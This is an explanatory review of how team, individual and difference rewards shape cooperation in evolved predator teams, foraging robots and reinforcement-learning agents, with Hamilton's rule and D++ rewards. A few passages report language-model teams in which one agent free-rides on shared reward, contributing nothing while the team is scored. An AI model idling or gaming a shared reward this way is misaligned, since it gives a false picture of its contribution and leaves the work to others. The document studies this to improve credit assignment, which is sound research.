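| Genome | Prey caught per trial | Final distance to prey 0 | Final distance to prey 1 |
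|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 12 |

B dominates C because it catches as many prey and ends closer to both. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A catches more and B gets closer. A and B therefore form the top layer, called the Pareto front, and C falls into the layer below.

In every generation, the program pools a subpopulation's 200 parents with their 200 children and sorts all 400 genomes into layers. It sets aside the genomes that no other genome dominates as the top layer, then repeats this with the rest. It fills the 200 places in the next generation from the top layer down. If the last layer is too big for the remaining places, the program keeps the genomes whose scores differ most from their neighbours' scores, which maintains different trade-offs in the population.

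The method becomes less selective as the number of scores grows. With six scores, a genome has six chances to beat a rival on at least one, so fewer genomes dominate one another and more end up in the top layer. Rollins and Schrum therefore had reason to doubt that combining individual and team fitness would work.

They also compared ordinary networks with two-module networks, which have two sets of the usual five outputs. Each set has an extra output called a preference neuron. At every step, the set whose preference neuron has the higher output determines the action, so evolution can give one predator two ways of behaving and a rule for switching between them.

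With ordinary networks, teams bred on team fitness caught significantly fewer prey than teams bred on individual fitness or on all six scores combined. The latter two groups did almost equally well, and both caught nearly every prey. With two-module networks, the difference almost disappeared. Teams bred on any of the three sets of scores caught nearly all the prey in nearly every trial, and most of their improvement came by generation 150.

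Under individual fitness, ordinary networks produced clear blockers, predators that slowed down or stopped while their team-mates got back into position. Under team fitness, even the predator most like a blocker kept moving towards the prey. These teams needed exact timing to close the trap, and the prey often escaped. Two-module predators mostly used one module for chasing and the other for herding, blocking and changing position.

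Southwestern University's *Teams of Coevolved Predators in a Predator/Prey Grid World* describes videos of one champion team from each version. Over three filmed trials, the team of ordinary networks bred on team fitness caught four of the six prey, the same number as the team bred on individual fitness. The videos show how the teams hunted, but the evidence that one group hunted better comes from the 30 runs.

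A poster by Rollins reports a smaller experiment, with ten runs of 500 generations, in which the scores also included the length of the trial. Individual selection again beat team selection, but this time combining the two worked best. The experiment makes the poor result for team fitness less likely to be a fluke, although it comes from the same university and uses much the same task.

### Was team reward to blame, or the distance term?

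Rollins and Schrum were surprised that team fitness produced less teamwork, and they suspected the cause was TeamDist, which scores all the predators on their average distance from the prey at the end of a trial. Suppose a trial ends with an aggressor 2 squares from the prey, a herder 5 squares away and a blocker 40 squares away, waiting to cut the prey off. Their average distance from the prey is 15.7 squares. If the blocker joins the chase instead and ends 4 squares from the prey, the average falls to 3.7. All three predators then get a better distance score, even though none of them is in position to cut the prey off.

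The example shows that TeamDist discourages blocking when the hunt ends without a catch, but it doesn't show why IndDist should be any better. By leaving its post, the blocker cuts its own distance from 40 to 4, which gains it 36 points under IndDist and 12 under TeamDist. Pareto selection depends only on which score is higher, so both functions favor the blocker that leaves. If the blocker's presence had helped its team-mates get closer to the prey, TeamDist would have given it some credit for that, and IndDist would not.

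Rollins and Schrum add that, under TeamDist, a distant blocker also lowers the aggressor's score, which would encourage more aggressive behavior overall. But an aggressor competes only with other genomes in its own subpopulation, and they all draw their partners at random from the same two groups. A low score caused by a distant blocker is therefore mostly bad luck, which makes the scores noisier without clearly favoring aggression. Rollins and Schrum also suggest that separate subpopulations protect early blockers from competition with chasers, but the teams bred on team fitness had them too.

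Two other features of the experiment may have helped individual fitness. First, a blocker often makes the catch itself, and IndCatch then rewards blocking directly. Second, when several predators are equally close, the prey picks at random which one to flee, so it may run into the blocker as easily as into the aggressor.

The individual distance score also includes a shared reward, because when any predator catches a prey, every predator's distance from that prey becomes 0, the best possible value. This reward is largest for the predators that were farthest away. If the aggressor in the example had made the catch, the blocker's score would have risen from −40 to 0, and the aggressor's only from −2 to 0.

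The experiment therefore changed both who got credit for a catch and whose distance counted. In ordinary networks, one set of team scores worked worse than one set of individual scores, but this does not show that team reward is inferior in general. Rollins and Schrum leave open whether their result depends on these particular fitness functions.

The most informative missing test would combine TeamCatch with IndDist. If teams with this combination did as well as teams with only individual scores, TeamDist would be the likely cause of the poor results. If they did as badly as teams with only team scores, the cause would more likely be the shared credit for catches. The opposite combination, IndCatch with TeamDist, would show whether the problem arises only when both team scores are used. Both combinations have three scores, as do the versions that need explaining, so any weakening of Pareto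 selection from extra scores would not confound the comparison.

The version with all six scores included TeamDist and did well, but we can't tell from it which reward is better, because under Pareto selection a genome can survive on its individual scores however poor its team scores are. The two-module result is more helpful because those predators learned to block and herd with TeamDist and TeamCatch as their only scores, so team fitness cannot have made cooperation impossible. Rollins and Schrum think a second module lets a behaviour that is only slightly useful at first survive until it improves.

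Rajagopalan and colleagues had found the opposite ranking in 2011, on a torus of the same size with three predators and prey that fled in much the same way. Their experiment differed in the number of prey, the networks and the method of selection, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. Still, the conflicting results make it hard to defend a general rule in favor of individual fitness.

### Lazy team-mates

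Even a team fitness that counts only catches allows free riding. Chen and Gao found in 2020 that scoring their three predator robots on full team performance usually produced a "lazy individual", though they observed this in preliminary experiments and give no figures. They suspected the task was too easy for three predators.

Their method of evolution makes that plausible. The program evolved one predator at a time and tested each candidate alongside the best partners from the previous generation. If those partners catch the prey in nearly every trial, all the candidates get nearly the same team fitness, and selection between them is close to random. A mutation that makes a candidate stand still then barely lowers its fitness, so selection neither favors nor removes it.

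Chen and Gao's individual score avoids this because a trial ends as soon as one predator makes a catch. The others are then scored on the distance they have reached, so an excellent hunter lowers its team-mates' scores, and selection favors predators that get to the prey sooner. The risk is that all three will simply chase the prey. Chen and Gao doubted that this had happened because they would have expected severe collisions, but that is indirect evidence of cooperation.

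An agent can score higher by idling when effort is penalized. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a two-agent game. Both agents receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and each agent that works loses 0.4 points. If only one works, the worker ends up with 0.6 and the idler with 1. Neither has a reason to change, because the worker would get 0 by stopping and the idler would get only 0.6 by starting.

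This free riding is unfair but efficient. The two agents earn 1.6 between them but would earn only 1.2 if both worked, so measuring their total reward would not reveal a problem. It appears when the partners change, because two idlers together earn nothing.

Qu and colleagues found free riding in a simulated kitchen. Two agents shared 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot, while each lost 0.2 points for every movement and 2 for a collision. A standard form of reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns separately, always ended with one agent doing the work and the other avoiding movement. When the experimenters paired agents from different training runs, pairs of free riders did badly.

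Qu and colleagues also trained two chasers to catch a runner, with a shared point for each contact. The chasers did well with the partner and runner they had trained with, but their scores fell sharply when either was new. The researchers attribute this partly to free riding and partly to habits that suited only the original partner or runner. The drop in score alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

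To fix this, they trained each agent with an adversary in its partner's place. The adversary tried to lower the agent's score without straying too far from how the partner really behaved. An agent that relies on its partner to do everything scores very poorly with such an adversary. In the kitchen, free riding disappeared and the agents' scores rose. In the chasing game, the chasers trained this way did slightly worse in the setting they had trained in, but performed almost as well with agents they had not trained with.

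Teams of language models can develop lazy members too. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied pairs in which a planner and a solver take turns working on a mathematics problem. It examined ReMA, an existing training method in which both members share the reward for the final answer and every turn gets the same credit. The solver often wrote nothing, or just repeated or summarized what the planner had written.

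To measure each member's contribution, Zhang and colleagues hid one step of the dialogue from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The team also averaged lower than a single model across seven mathematics benchmarks. With 7 billion parameters, a model scored 52.0 percent when trained as a pair with ReMA and 55.1 percent when trained alone. With 14 billion parameters, the scores were 57.2 and 58.1 percent.

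Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for a dialogue by its number of turns. Suppose two dialogues reach the right answer, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets half the credit in the short dialogue and a sixth in the long one, so training reinforces the short dialogue's turns three times as strongly. Early in training, dialogues with a lazy solver tended to be shorter, so the formula favored them.

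For wrong answers, the same division should discourage turns in the short dialogue more strongly than turns in the long one, but Zhang and colleagues write that the short dialogue is penalized less. Their explanation is therefore more convincing for successful dialogues than for failed ones.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not end it. Zhang and colleagues also added a bonus for steps that influenced what came next and a reward for useful decisions to discard earlier work and start again. With all three changes, the smaller model's average rose to 58.4 percent. On OlympiadBench, one of the harder benchmarks, it scored 52.3 percent with the full method, 47.9 percent with the division restored, and 45.3 percent without the influence bonus. Shared reward alone therefore doesn't explain how lazy these teams became.

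*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free riding under shared reward among five recurring failures in teams of language-model agents. Other researchers still consider a plain team reward workable. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every language-model agent on one collective reward, without estimating individual contributions. It cites studies from 2020 and 2022 in which game-playing agents with shared parameters, trained on team reward alone, matched methods designed to assign credit. But shared parameters don't fully prevent laziness, which arose in Zhang and colleagues' system even though the planner and solver were the same model with different instructions.

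Whether an idle member is a problem also depends on what the designer wants. *s³* (2026) trains groups of language models with the reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × min(1, tokens used / tokens allowed)),

where S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Tokens are the pieces of text that the agents write, counted over the whole team. Suppose four agents have equal allowances. If one solves the problem with its full allowance while the others write nothing, every agent receives 0.94. If all four use their full allowances, each receives 0.75. The reward thus favors idle agents whenever the others can manage without them. But a team that fails gets nothing however little it writes, so staying silent doesn't pay on a problem that needs several agents.

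## Does the answer depend on whether team-mates share genes?

In Rollins and Schrum's experiment, each predator came from its own subpopulation, so it mattered which predator got the credit for a catch. If all three had carried the same genome, every point would have counted for that genome, whoever earned it, and a predator that gave up a catch to help a team-mate would have lost nothing. The choice between individual and team fitness therefore depends on whether team-mates are copies or different agents.

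Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, varied genetic team composition and level of selection together. Their robots foraged for tokens instead of hunting fleeing prey, and no robot had to do a different job from the others, so the results bear only indirectly on pursuit.

### Ten robots and two sizes of token

Each team had ten small wheeled robots in a simulated arena 50 centimetres square. The robots had to find tokens and push them to a strip along one wall. One robot could push a small token, but large tokens needed at least two robots. A neural network with three hidden neurons steered each robot, and a 256-bit genome set the network's weights. The task had three versions.

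| Task | Tokens in the arena | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | 1 to the robot that delivers the token |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | 1 to each of the ten team members |
| Altruistic foraging | 6 small and 4 large | Small: 1 to the robot that delivers it. Large: 1 to each of the ten team members |

A team's score was the sum of its members' scores, so a large token added ten points to the total and a small token added one.

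For each task, Waibel and colleagues bred teams in four ways. A homogeneous team had ten copies of one genome, while a heterogeneous team had ten different genomes from a single large population. Under individual selection, the program picked parents from the robots in all the teams by their own scores. Under team selection, it picked teams by their total scores and, if a team was heterogeneous, took one of its members at random as the parent.

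All four designs used roulette-wheel selection, which makes a candidate's chance of becoming a parent proportional to its score. A candidate with four points is twice as likely to become a parent as one with two.

Every population had 100 teams and evolved for 300 generations. In each generation, every team foraged ten times for three minutes each, with the robots and tokens placed at random. The researchers repeated each of the twelve combinations of task and design 20 times, then tested the best final teams another 1,000 times.

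### Robots that can work alone

In individual foraging, heterogeneous teams under individual selection did best and brought in nearly every token. Homogeneous teams scored lower under either kind of selection, and heterogeneous teams under team selection came last.

The heterogeneous teams won, but they had also tested more genomes. A hundred heterogeneous teams contain 1,000 different genomes, each of which gets ten trials. A hundred homogeneous teams contain only 100 genomes, but ten copies of each forage in every trial, which gives a more precise measure of its fitness. To make the testing equal, Waibel and colleagues gave homogeneous teams one trial instead of ten and cut the heterogeneous population to 100 robots. Both designs then tested 100 genomes ten times each, and the difference in performance disappeared. The heterogeneous teams had done better on this easy task because their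 design tested more genomes, even though it measured each one less precisely.

Among homogeneous teams, it made no difference whether the program selected robots or teams. This follows from the arithmetic of roulette-wheel selection. Let fᵢ be the score of robot i and T the sum of all scores in the population. Under individual selection, robot i becomes a parent with probability fᵢ/T. A genome with ten copies has ten chances, which add up to

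f₁/T + f₂/T + … + f₁₀/T = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₀)/T.

The right-hand side is the team's total divided by the population's total, which is exactly the team's chance under team selection.

Other selection methods can break this equality. Suppose one copy of genome A delivers three tokens and the other nine deliver none, while five copies of genome B deliver one token each. Under roulette-wheel selection, A and B have chances in the ratio 3 to 5 under both kinds of selection. If the program instead keeps the highest-scoring robots, it selects A's three-token copy first, although B's team did better. Waibel and colleagues tested this by keeping the best 30 percent of the population, and found no significant difference between the two kinds of selection in any of the three tasks.

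Team selection worked badly on heterogeneous teams because every member had the same chance of becoming a parent, a tenth of its team's chance, regardless of what it had done. A robot that delivered four tokens was no more likely to become a parent than a team-mate that spun in a corner. A good robot still raised its team's total, but its partners' scores obscured this. Running ten trials didn't solve the problem because the team stayed the same in all of them.

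The program also broke up successful teams. It chose each new robot's parents separately, so ten robots that worked well together had their offspring scattered across many teams. The poor result is therefore evidence against selecting teams and then reshuffling them. It is weaker evidence about programs that copy a heterogeneous team as a unit, as Haynes and colleagues' program did.

### Robots that need each other

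In cooperative foraging, the ranking reversed, and homogeneous teams did significantly better than heterogeneous ones, with best scores up to 70 percent higher. The level of selection now made no difference to either kind of team. In a heterogeneous team, all ten members got the same points for every large token, so selecting robots by their own scores was the same as selecting them by their team's score.

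To find the cause of the gap, Waibel and colleagues first equalised the number of genomes and trials, as before, but the gap remained. They then also changed the scoring, giving 5 points to each of the two robots that carried a large token and nothing to the other eight. The total was still ten points, but only the robots that had done the work received them. With this change, heterogeneous teams did better under individual selection than under team selection, though homogeneous teams still outperformed both.

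Poor credit assignment was therefore only part of the problem. Waibel and colleagues suggest that the rest came from the difficulty of coordinating with unfamiliar partners. A robot in a homogeneous team works only with copies of itself, whereas a robot in a heterogeneous team has to push alongside any of nine different partners, and its offspring will have nine others. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

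In altruistic foraging, homogeneous teams again scored highest. The two heterogeneous designs had similar totals but behaved quite differently. Under individual selection, heterogeneous teams delivered most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. Under team selection, they delivered a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones, as homogeneous teams did. Team selection had favored the more valuable large tokens, but so inefficiently that the totals were no better.

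### How cooperation collapsed

Waibel and colleagues then showed that changing who got the points could undo cooperation that had evolved. They bred heterogeneous teams under individual selection, with both sizes of token in the arena. For the first 300 generations, each large token earned its two carriers 5 points each. By generation 300, the teams were delivering a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones.

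At generation 300, the researchers changed the reward for a large token to 1 point for each of the ten team members, so it was still worth ten points to the team. But the robots soon turned to small tokens, and by generation 500 they were delivering a smaller share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The teams' total scores had also fallen significantly.

The two payment rules make it clear why. Let s be the number of small tokens a robot delivers, k the number of large tokens it helps to carry, and L the number of large tokens the whole team delivers. The robot's fitness is

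s + 5k before generation 300,

s + L afterwards.

Under the later rule, L is the same for all ten members, so their fitness can differ only if they deliver different numbers of small tokens.

Suppose a team delivers three large tokens and four small ones. One member, a carrier, helps with two of the large tokens, and another, a collector, delivers two of the small ones.

| Payment for a large token | Carrier's fitness | Collector's fitness | Team total |
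|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points to each of two carriers | 10 | 2 | 34 |
| 1 point to each of ten members | 3 | 5 | 34 |

The team does the same work and has the same total in both rows. The carrier is five times as likely as the collector to become a parent under the earlier reward, but under the later one the collector is more likely to, by 5 to 3.

However, robots compete with the members of every team, including their own, so it also matters what the carrier would gain by changing its behaviour. If it abandons its two large tokens, which then stay where they are, and delivers the last two small tokens instead, it gets one point from the remaining large token and two from the small ones, so it still scores 3. Its nine team-mates lose two points each, and the team's total falls from 34 to 16. The carrier therefore moves up relative to its team-mates without losing any points.

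In practice, desertion would often raise a robot's own score. A robot can deliver a small token alone, without waiting for a partner, and if another robot takes its place at the large token, the deserter still gets its point for that one too. As carriers become rarer, the remaining ones probably have to wait longer for a partner, which makes carrying even less rewarding.

Average fitness fell even though the program favored the highest-scoring robots in every generation. Roulette-wheel selection depends on each robot's share of the points, and a robot can increase its share while the total shrinks. The collapse was incomplete, and Waibel and colleagues attribute this to the robots' simple networks, which could not reliably distinguish large tokens from small ones.

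Homogeneous teams don't have this problem under the same reward scheme. If desertion cuts the team's total from 34 to 16, it cuts the shared genome's chance of reproducing by more than half. Homogeneous teams kept foraging for large tokens under both kinds of selection.

### Hamilton's rule

Biologists had met the same problem in nature, where worker ants, for example, give up reproduction to help their colony. In 1964, William Hamilton proposed that a behaviour which costs its performer and benefits others can spread when

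rb − c > 0,

where c is the performer's loss in fitness, b is the recipients' gain, and r is the genetic relatedness between them. A low r means that the recipient is unlikely to pass on the performer's genes. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, illustrate the rule with human relatives. For brothers, r is 1/2, so an act that costs one unit of fitness must bring the brother more than two. For cousins, r is 1/8, and the benefit must be more than eight.

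Copies of one genome have r = 1, so under the rule a benefit to a team-mate counts as much as a benefit to oneself. Robots assigned to teams at random have r = 0, because they are no more alike than any two robots in the population. Among them, helping spreads only if the helper has a net gain. When carriers got 5 points each, they had a net gain, and cooperation evolved without any relatedness. With the shared reward they no longer did, and because r was 0, the large benefit to the team could not make up for this.

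A designer who wants agents to cooperate even when doing so lowers their own fitness can therefore make team-mates more closely related or reward helpers enough to fully offset the loss. Rewarding helpers requires a way to identify who helped.

Floreano and colleagues tested relatedness in a simpler model, in which colonies of 20 simulated ants collected food. A small item gave 1 point to the ant that fetched it. A large item needed two ants and gave 16 points, shared equally among all 20, so each ant got 0.8. Two ants that fetched a large item together instead of a small one each therefore lost 0.2 points each, while their 18 nest-mates gained 14.4 points in total. Even a relatedness of about 0.03 should make this cooperation worthwhile. Homogeneous colonies earned significantly more than heterogeneous ones, and the level of selection again made no significant difference to homogeneous colonies.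 The ants chose among ready-made behaviours and had no neural networks, so the advantage of shared genes does not depend on how hard it is to evolve a controller.

These experiments compare only r = 0 with r = 1. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested values in between. Eight simulated robots collected eight food items, and an extra output in each robot's network determined whether it kept or shared each item it delivered. A robot received c points for an item it kept. If it shared the item, it received nothing and the other seven robots split b points equally.

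The researchers set relatedness by varying how many robots in each group of eight shared a genome. In a group with seven copies of one genome and one outsider, the chance that two randomly chosen members are copies of each other is (7 × 6)/(8 × 7), or 0.75. Groups with six copies and two different outsiders gave about 0.54, and groups split into three, three and two copies gave 0.25. Groups of unrelated robots and groups of eight identical robots brought the number of relatedness levels to five. For each combination of relatedness level and one of five cost-to-benefit ratios, the researchers evolved 20 populations of 200 groups over 500 generations.

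Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever it was smaller. For example, if the sharer loses one point and the others gain two, sharing should spread at a relatedness of 0.75 and die out at 0.25. Where r equalled c/b, selection acted neither for nor against sharing. The proportion of shared items then stayed around its starting value of one half on average, but varied widely between populations.

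The robot experiment's agreement with Hamilton's rule is impressive because many derivations of the rule assume that mutations have small and separate effects, whereas many mutations in the experiment had large effects and some changed both foraging and sharing. The agreement is also more informative than fitting the rule to behaviour afterwards. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) points out that the most general version of the rule applies to every case of natural selection, which leaves room for debate about what it explains. In the experiment, the researchers set the costs and benefits themselves and could then see whether sharing evolved where the rule predicted.

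In the experiment, the value of a shared item still did not depend on how many other robots shared. This simplification matters for hunting, where a blocker's help may be worth a whole catch if there is a chaser and nothing otherwise, so b has no fixed value that a designer could put into the rule.

Other robot experiments support the broad conclusion that relatedness favors costly help. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016), robots without memory foraged in pairs, in ten simulations with random partners and ten with copies of themselves. Robots with random partners evolved to help less often than chance would produce, which means they actively avoided helping, while those paired with copies of themselves helped often.

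Relatedness isn't always necessary, though. Floreano and Keller, in *Methods for Artificial Evolution of Truly Cooperative Robots*, describe robots that could use coloured lights to show team-mates where food or poison was, at some disadvantage to themselves. Signalling evolved among related robots and among unrelated robots under team selection, but not among unrelated robots under individual selection. Team selection can thus sustain help that disadvantages the helper even among unrelated robots, although it was a slow way to breed good foragers.

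### Hunts that need different roles

Two robots pushing a large token together can both behave the same way. Catching prey as fast as the predators requires some predators to chase and others to block, and this division of roles may be harder for copies of one genome. Waibel and colleagues did not study tasks that reward specialisation or teams whose members are partly related, and they acknowledge both limitations.

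In the master's thesis *A Comparison of Predator Teams with Distinct Genetic Similarity Levels*, Yalçın (2009) evolved four predators to catch one prey on a 31-by-31 grid that wraps around at the edges. The prey moved as fast as the predators and fled from the nearest one it could see. A predator caught it by moving onto its square. The four predators shared one genome in the first design, formed two pairs with one genome per pair in the second, and each had their own genome in the third. Every genome in a team came from a separate population.

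Yalçın used team fitness for all the teams, with a formula similar to Yong and Miikkulainen's. The predators could see 4, 8 or 12 squares in each direction. Yalçın ran each design ten times for 200 generations and tested the resulting teams on the same 100 starting positions.

Teams with one shared genome had the lowest average fitness at every range of vision, the opposite of their result in cooperative foraging. Teams with four separate genomes did best when the predators could see only 4 squares, and teams of two pairs did best at 8 and 12 squares.

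The heterogeneous teams still did better when Yalçın ran them with four populations of 25, which made 100 genomes in all, the same number as in the homogeneous design. Their advantage therefore did not come simply from having more genomes to choose from. They also had only a quarter as many practice hunts, because 25 of these teams hunted in each generation, compared with 100 homogeneous teams.

The predators' behaviour helps explain the ranking. With short vision, the members of a homogeneous team often all chased the prey, which then escaped. With 12 squares of vision, more of these teams travelled as a group and then split into chasers and blockers near the prey. Members of teams with four separate genomes took different roles even with short vision, but they spread out so far that they lost time closing the trap. Teams of two pairs stayed together as homogeneous teams did and divided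 the work from the start.

Wider vision improved the homogeneous teams, but it improved the other designs more, so the gap in average fitness remained. When predators could see 12 squares, however, the three best homogeneous teams came close to the three best teams of each other design. Good vision may therefore allow identical predators to divide up roles without making evolution reliably produce teams that do. Each design had only ten runs, so the differences between designs are less certain than the poor average result for homogeneous teams, which appeared at all three vision ranges.

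Yalçın also compared two ways of selecting heterogeneous teams at the middle range. One kept successful teams together when choosing parents, and the other chose parents in each population separately, which produced new combinations. The intact teams were ahead early on, but by generation 200 the two methods reached about the same fitness. Selecting whole heterogeneous teams therefore worked here, unlike in the foraging experiments, where the program scattered their members.

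Teams whose members had different genomes also did better in earlier pursuit experiments. According to Yalçın, Yong and Miikkulainen found that these heterogeneous teams did much better than homogeneous teams when the predators could sense one another. Haynes and Sen found a small advantage for heterogeneous teams, which could get out of deadlocks that trapped identical predators.

Nitschke (2003), in *Emergence of Cooperation in a Multiple Predator, Single Prey Game*, tried three designs. In the "single pool" design, all the predator robots shared one genome. The second design added a learning mechanism to the shared genome, and the third, "multiple pools", gave the robots different genomes. The score depended on how much the team slowed down a prey robot that steered around obstacles. Yalçın reports that the teams with mixed genomes did better on several measures and developed more varied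 roles. The prey only avoided obstacles, so the task was different from catching prey that ran away.

Nitschke later helped to develop Collective Neuro-Evolution (CONE), which evolves several controllers together and uses the specialisation that emerges among them to improve the team's results. In *Evolving Behavioral Specialization in Robot Teams to Solve a Collective Construction Task* (Nitschke, Schut and Eiben, 2012), simulated robots gathered blocks and assembled them in set sequences. CONE outperformed two related methods at the team sizes tested. All three methods used cooperative coevolution, so the experiment compares ways of evolving specialists and does not show whether specialists were better than genetically identical robots for that task.

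### One population or several

The best design depends on what the agents have to do and what the program can measure. If agents can work alone and the program can measure what each one did, individual selection in a heterogeneous population can test many genomes quickly. If agents have to help one another but can all behave alike, homogeneous teams are the safer choice, because the program doesn't need to record who helped. Floreano and Keller, for example, describe flying robots that had to form a radio network between rescuers. The score was the amount of data the network carried, which could not be split into individual contributions, so the researchers used related robots and team selection.

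In the pursuit experiments, predators that had to do different things at the same time did better with different genomes. But those genomes usually came from separate populations, so these teams are a different case from the foraging teams that Waibel and colleagues drew from one population.

If all team-mates come from a single population, a promising blocker's offspring may be placed in teams with three other blockers and nobody to drive the prey towards them. Recombination may also mix the blocker's genes with a chaser's. If each position in the team has its own population, the blocker's offspring keep the same position. The populations for the other positions can specialise in chasing, so a new blocker is likely to meet partners it can work with.

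Separate populations also keep a blocker from competing with chasers, so it avoids the relative disadvantage that the carrier had in the foraging experiment. They don't prevent every unintended strategy, though. If a robot's fitness is s + L, a small token still adds as much to its score as a large one. With team fitness, the small token adds one point and the large token ten, so candidates for every position do better by helping with the large one.

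With separate populations, the designer has to decide how to divide the team. Waibel and colleagues object that this solves part of the problem by hand before evolution begins. The objection is weaker for a small team of predators, because the designer can give each predator its own population without specifying which will block and which will chase. But Yalçın's two pairs did better than four separate predators at the wider ranges of vision, so one population per agent is not always the best division. For a team of a hundred, the designer would need either a hundred populations or a good guess at how many roles the task has.

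## Can each agent be rewarded for exactly what it adds to the team?

When each position has its own population, a blocker's offspring remain blockers. But under team fitness their scores still depend on their partners, and under individual fitness they depend on who makes the catch. A difference evaluation tries to avoid both problems by comparing the team's score with what it would have been without the agent.

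Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, define it as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ + cᵢ).

Here z is the record of what every agent did, and G(z) is the team's score. For the second term, the program removes everything agent i affected, which leaves z₋ᵢ, and puts a fixed default cᵢ in its place. The default is often nothing, so the comparison is with a team without agent i. If four robots collect ten samples, and the record without robot 3 contains seven, then D₃ = 10 − 7 = 3.

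### Why it follows the team's score

Suppose agent i changes its behaviour while everything else stays the same, so that the record changes from z to z′. The subtracted term is identical before and after, because it leaves agent i out both times. Therefore

Dᵢ(z′) − Dᵢ(z) = G(z′) − G(z),

and any change that raises an agent's D raises the team's score by the same amount. Counting each predator's own catches gives no such guarantee, because a predator can raise its count by taking a catch from a team-mate.

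Team fitness has the same property, since it is G. Unlike team fitness, D removes much of the luck in which teammates a genome gets. If a team of 100 earns the sum of its members' contributions, the contributions of the other 99 appear in both terms of D and cancel, so a single trial is enough to isolate a genome's own contribution. When contributions depend on each other, as in a hunt, some of the luck remains.

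The default that replaces a missing agent needs to be chosen carefully. In one of Colby and Tumer's test tasks, agents had to spread out over a plane, and G was the average distance from each agent to its nearest team-mate. Removing an agent always leaves the others more room, so Colby and Tumer considered simple removal a poor basis for scoring agents. They instead replaced the missing agent with a default one whose distance to its nearest neighbour was always 1.

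If the program leaves the other agents' distances as recorded, D reduces to (δᵢ − 1)/N, where δᵢ is agent i's distance to its nearest neighbour and N is the size of the team. This is easy to compute, but it leaves out how agent i crowds the others. Suppose three team-mates stand 8.7 units apart at the corners of a triangle. Agent i leaves a crowd, where its nearest neighbour was 1 unit away, and moves to the middle of the triangle, 5 units from each corner. Its distance rises by 4, but the distances of the three team-mates each fall by 3.7, so the team is worse off. The guarantee fails here because the subtracted term still contains distances that agent i can change.

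### A hunt that takes two

Suppose three predators hunt one prey. G is 1 if at least two predators are next to the prey when the trial ends, and 0 otherwise. The default for each predator is to be absent.

| Predators next to the prey | G | D for each predator next to it | D for each predator elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (none there) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (none there) |

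When two predators are in place, D gives each of them 1 because both are needed. It gives an idle third predator 0, whereas team fitness would give it 1, so D removes the reward for free riding.

When three predators are in place, the hunt succeeds but each gets 0, because the other two would have succeeded without it. The values of D therefore don't add up to the team's score, since they total 2 when two predators succeed and 0 when three do. Giving all three 0 does little harm, because once one wanders off, the other two get 1 each and selection favors staying. It may even help if there is other prey for the third predator to hunt.

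The case with one predator in place is more serious. That predator has done half of what the hunt requires but gets the same score as one that went nowhere near the prey. Two predators therefore have to discover the right behaviour in the same trial before either is rewarded.

### Imaginary partners

*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer, 2016) calls a task loosely coupled if it consists of many jobs that one robot can do alone, and tightly coupled if it needs several robots at once. *The Power of Suggestion* (Zerbel and Tumer) gives the example of a table that takes three agents to move. An agent that tries to lift it alone has chosen the right action but gets no reward for it.

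The chance of succeeding by accident falls quickly as the number of agents required grows. Suppose each predator in an early generation independently ends up next to the prey in one trial out of 20. Two particular predators are then both next to it in one trial out of 400, and three in one out of 8,000. D is as uninformative as G in all other trials.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues' remedy, D++, adds imaginary copies of the agent to the record and measures how much they would have improved the team's score:

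D⁺⁺ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n extra copies of agent i) − G(z)] / n.

In the hunt that requires two predators, a lone predator next to the prey gets (1 − 0)/1 = 1 when the program adds one copy of it. A predator on the far side of the board gets 0, because its copy is there too. If the hunt requires three, a lone predator next to the prey gets 0 with one copy and (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5 with two. If a real partner joins it, one copy completes the group and each of them gets 1. Dividing by the number of copies, n, therefore gives predators a higher reward when their group is closer to complete.

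D++ is useless once the group is complete, because more copies add nothing and every score drops to 0. Zerbel and Tumer's procedure therefore calculates D as well, and first compares it with D++ for the largest number of copies allowed. If D is at least as high, the agent gets D. Otherwise the procedure adds copies one at a time until the score rises, and the agent gets that score.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ by coevolving neural networks for teams of exploring robots. In some experiments, 12 robots of one type had to observe 10 points of interest, and each point needed three observers, or six in a harder version. In others, nine robots of three types had to observe 15 points, each of which needed one robot of every type, or three of one type and one of each of the others. D++ did better than both G and D. For the mixed teams, the researchers plotted performance against the number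 of times the program computed the team score, which fairly accounts for D++'s extra calculations.

An imagined copy of an agent cannot complete a group that lacks a different type of agent. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer trained 18 rovers of three types, using reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Rovers rewarded using imagined copies of themselves failed to learn to coordinate, as did rovers that received the team's reward.

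Dixit and colleagues' solution was to let each rover learn from experience which types of imaginary partner tended to produce a reward. This did over 40 percent better than choosing the types at random, and it still worked well with 15 types. But when the rovers began with a strong, false belief about which types they needed, they never learned the right ones. The failure of plain copies is hard to reconcile with Rahmattalabi and colleagues' success with mixed teams. The experiments differed in both team size and training method, so the cause of the conflicting results is unclear.

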